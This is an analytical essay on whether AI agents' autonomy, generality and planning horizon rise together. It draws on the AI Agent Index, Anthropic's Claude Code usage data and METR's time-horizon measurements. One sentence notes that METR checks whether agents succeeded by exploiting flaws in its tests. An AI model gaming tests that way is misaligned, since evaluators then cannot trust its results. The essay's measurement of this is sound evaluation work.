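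Correlating each product's release date with its autonomy grade would show only whether newer products were more autonomous on 31 December 2025, the date the grades describe. It would not show whether autonomy has risen over time, because older products may have changed since their release.

The release-date figure of 24 out of 30 is also weak evidence that releases are accelerating. If companies launched 15 agents every year and withdrew each one after two years, a catalogue would always contain 30 agents, all launched in the previous two years. Releases probably did accelerate, though, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also found a surge of qualifying products in late 2024 and 2025.

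Comparing the two editions of the Index doesn't show whether the three have risen together, because the 2024 edition has no L1 to L5 grades. Only nine fields stayed the same, while the team added 16, reworked 16 and deleted eight.

The history of particular products is better evidence. ChatGPT and Perplexity both launched in 2022 and gained agentic features later. By the end of 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Agent, which reaches L4, and Perplexity offered Comet, at L4 to L5, so the highest autonomy these companies offer has almost certainly risen. But ordinary ChatGPT still waits for a new prompt after each set of actions, and the Index puts such chat assistants at L1 to L3. OpenAI has therefore raised the top of its range without making every product more autonomous.

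### Running time in Claude Code

Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, so the growth was confined to a very small share of turns.

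Anthropic noticed that the rise was smooth across model releases. If it depended only on the models' capabilities, we would expect a jump with each new model. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

This is plausible, but the smoothness is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which would turn an overnight jump into a week-long slope. The slope would be even longer if users took several weeks to switch to a new model or discover what it could do.

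The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. A change in users can shorten the 99.9th percentile turn without anyone supervising Claude more closely. If one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes, and new users who never start long jobs double the number of turns, then only one turn in two thousand lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls.

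According to the newsletter Latent Space, the figure rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If so, model releases may affect the figure more than the smooth rise suggests.

At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is some of the best evidence that ability and autonomy rose together, because it comes from one organisation using one product. However, the success rate covers only those tasks, and interventions per session could also have fallen because sessions became shorter.

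Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, counts actions instead of minutes. Anthropic found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. An average for the whole period can't show whether runs became longer, but the study does have a series for the kinds of work people did:

| Measure | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
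| Sessions spent fixing code | 33% | 19% |
| Sessions spent operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Sessions spent on writing and data analysis | About 10% | About 20% |
| Estimated value of the average session | Baseline | 27% higher |

Use of Claude Code became more varied, which suggests greater generality in practice. Part of the change may come from new kinds of users, since managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups of users outside software. A coding agent that could already write reports would look more general once people who needed reports started using it.

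Both the running times and the later study's figures cover only interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person sends prompts. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. That use probably includes much of the least supervised work, so autonomy could be rising quickly there without affecting either set of figures.

### METR's time horizons

The longest-running series related to planning horizon comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time. For most tasks, METR calculates the human time as the geometric mean of how long people's successful attempts took. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and checks whether the agent succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the test.

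A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2026 estimates rose quickly. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of nearly five hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. The two models' intervals overlap widely, but both models attempted the same tasks, so we can be more confident about which is better than about either one's horizon.

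*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that, by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. By Cotra's account, it had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, or grown less than fourfold per year.

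The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error would affect early and late models alike, so it would move the whole curve up or down without making it much steeper.

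The trend does depend somewhat on the choice of tasks, as METR (2026) found when it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. It had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In a separate note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) said that one correction might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

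### Progress in different domains

METR's comparisons between domains are some of the little evidence on whether horizon and generality rise together. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons in other domains, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

If horizons double at the same rate in every domain, a model's strengths remain just as uneven in relative terms, but it becomes useful in more domains. Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours in software and six minutes in operating a computer visually, and both double every four months. The second horizon passes one hour after about 13 months. Longer horizons therefore increase generality if we measure it by counting the domains in which a model can do an hour's work, but not if we measure it by how evenly the model performs across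 domains.

METR's results also come mainly from tasks that a program can grade. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when their work is graded as a whole. For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR therefore added work that requires judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a horizon of a working week in software isn't evidence of a similar horizon in research planning or philosophy.

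### Three measures that can move apart

Human task time, running time and granted autonomy depend on different things, so one can't be substituted for another. Only human task time is purely a measure of the task, and granted autonomy depends on what the user and the developer permit.

Improvements in AI can even make runs shorter. METR says agents finish tasks faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go instead of revising it repeatedly. A better model may therefore need fewer steps and less time for the same task. Anthropic also offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. That would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the agent spent the whole turn producing output, without changing the difficulty of the work or the user's trust in the agent.

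All three measures can change in different directions at once. Suppose a company's coding agent handles tasks that take a person two hours, running for 30 minutes without needing approval. The company upgrades to a model that handles four-hour tasks in 20 minutes, and connects it to the live website for the first time. Because mistakes now affect customers, the company requires approval for every change. Human task time has doubled, running time has fallen by a third, and autonomy has gone down. The Claude.ai records contain a real but slight split of this kind, as average autonomy rose between November 2025 and February 2026 while human task time fell a little.

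How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the project. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might finish a two-hour task in 30 minutes, so a user's sense of how much work they are delegating can be very different from METR's figure.

### Better models as a common cause

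Better base models are the most likely reason for all three traits to rise. A model that makes fewer mistakes can carry out longer plans and gives developers a reason to remove approval steps. Training on more kinds of work makes it more general. Almost all the products in the Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an improvement to one of these can affect many products within months. In Stein's census, general-purpose tools and tools that can act have also both gained a larger share of downloads.

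This can create a correlation across years even if the traits are unrelated within each year. The following eight products are invented, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Product | Release year | Autonomy | Generality | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2024 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2024 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 2026 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
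| G | 2026 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| H | 2026 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Within each year, every pair of traits has a correlation of zero. Between the two years, a better base model raises every score by two points. Across all eight products, each pair then has a correlation of 0.5. Pooling the two years produces this correlation, just as pooling agents with non-agents does in a catalogue.

Whether to remove the effect of the year depends on the question. Someone predicting what agents will be like in 2028 should keep it, because they want to know about the joint rise. But a regulator who wants to know whether limiting autonomy would also limit generality should compare products from the same year. In the invented data, 2026 products with an autonomy of 3 are as general, on average, as those with an autonomy of 5.

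A snapshot like the Index doesn't fully avoid this problem, because its products may run on models of different ages. Adjusting for each product's release date wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT launched in 2022 but has used much newer models since. A researcher would need to know which model each product used when it was graded.

### The gap between ability and granted autonomy

A new model can affect the three traits at different speeds. It changes what an agent can do as soon as it is released, but users may take months to change how they supervise the agent. Anthropic says this creates a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, the company cites the smooth growth in the length of the longest turns and the fall in interventions by its own employees.

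METR's horizons seem to support the idea, but they exaggerate the gap because they are based on a 50% chance of success, which is too low for most users. If the 50% horizon is five hours and b, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, is 1, METR's formula gives a horizon of 75 minutes for 80% success, about 16 minutes for 95%, and three minutes for 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation, since METR would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately. Even so, a user who checks on the agent every few minutes may be making a sensible choice rather than overlooking what the model can do. Mistakes in METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, whereas a user's agent might delete something important.

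The gap may be smaller still if benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

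These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores from a general index of AI capabilities into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the comparison changes how we should interpret the overhang. If agents can reliably do five hours of real work, users are leaving most of the agents' ability unused. If the reliable horizon at work is closer to ten minutes, close supervision reflects the agents' limits, and autonomy may be keeping pace with ability better than the benchmarks suggest.
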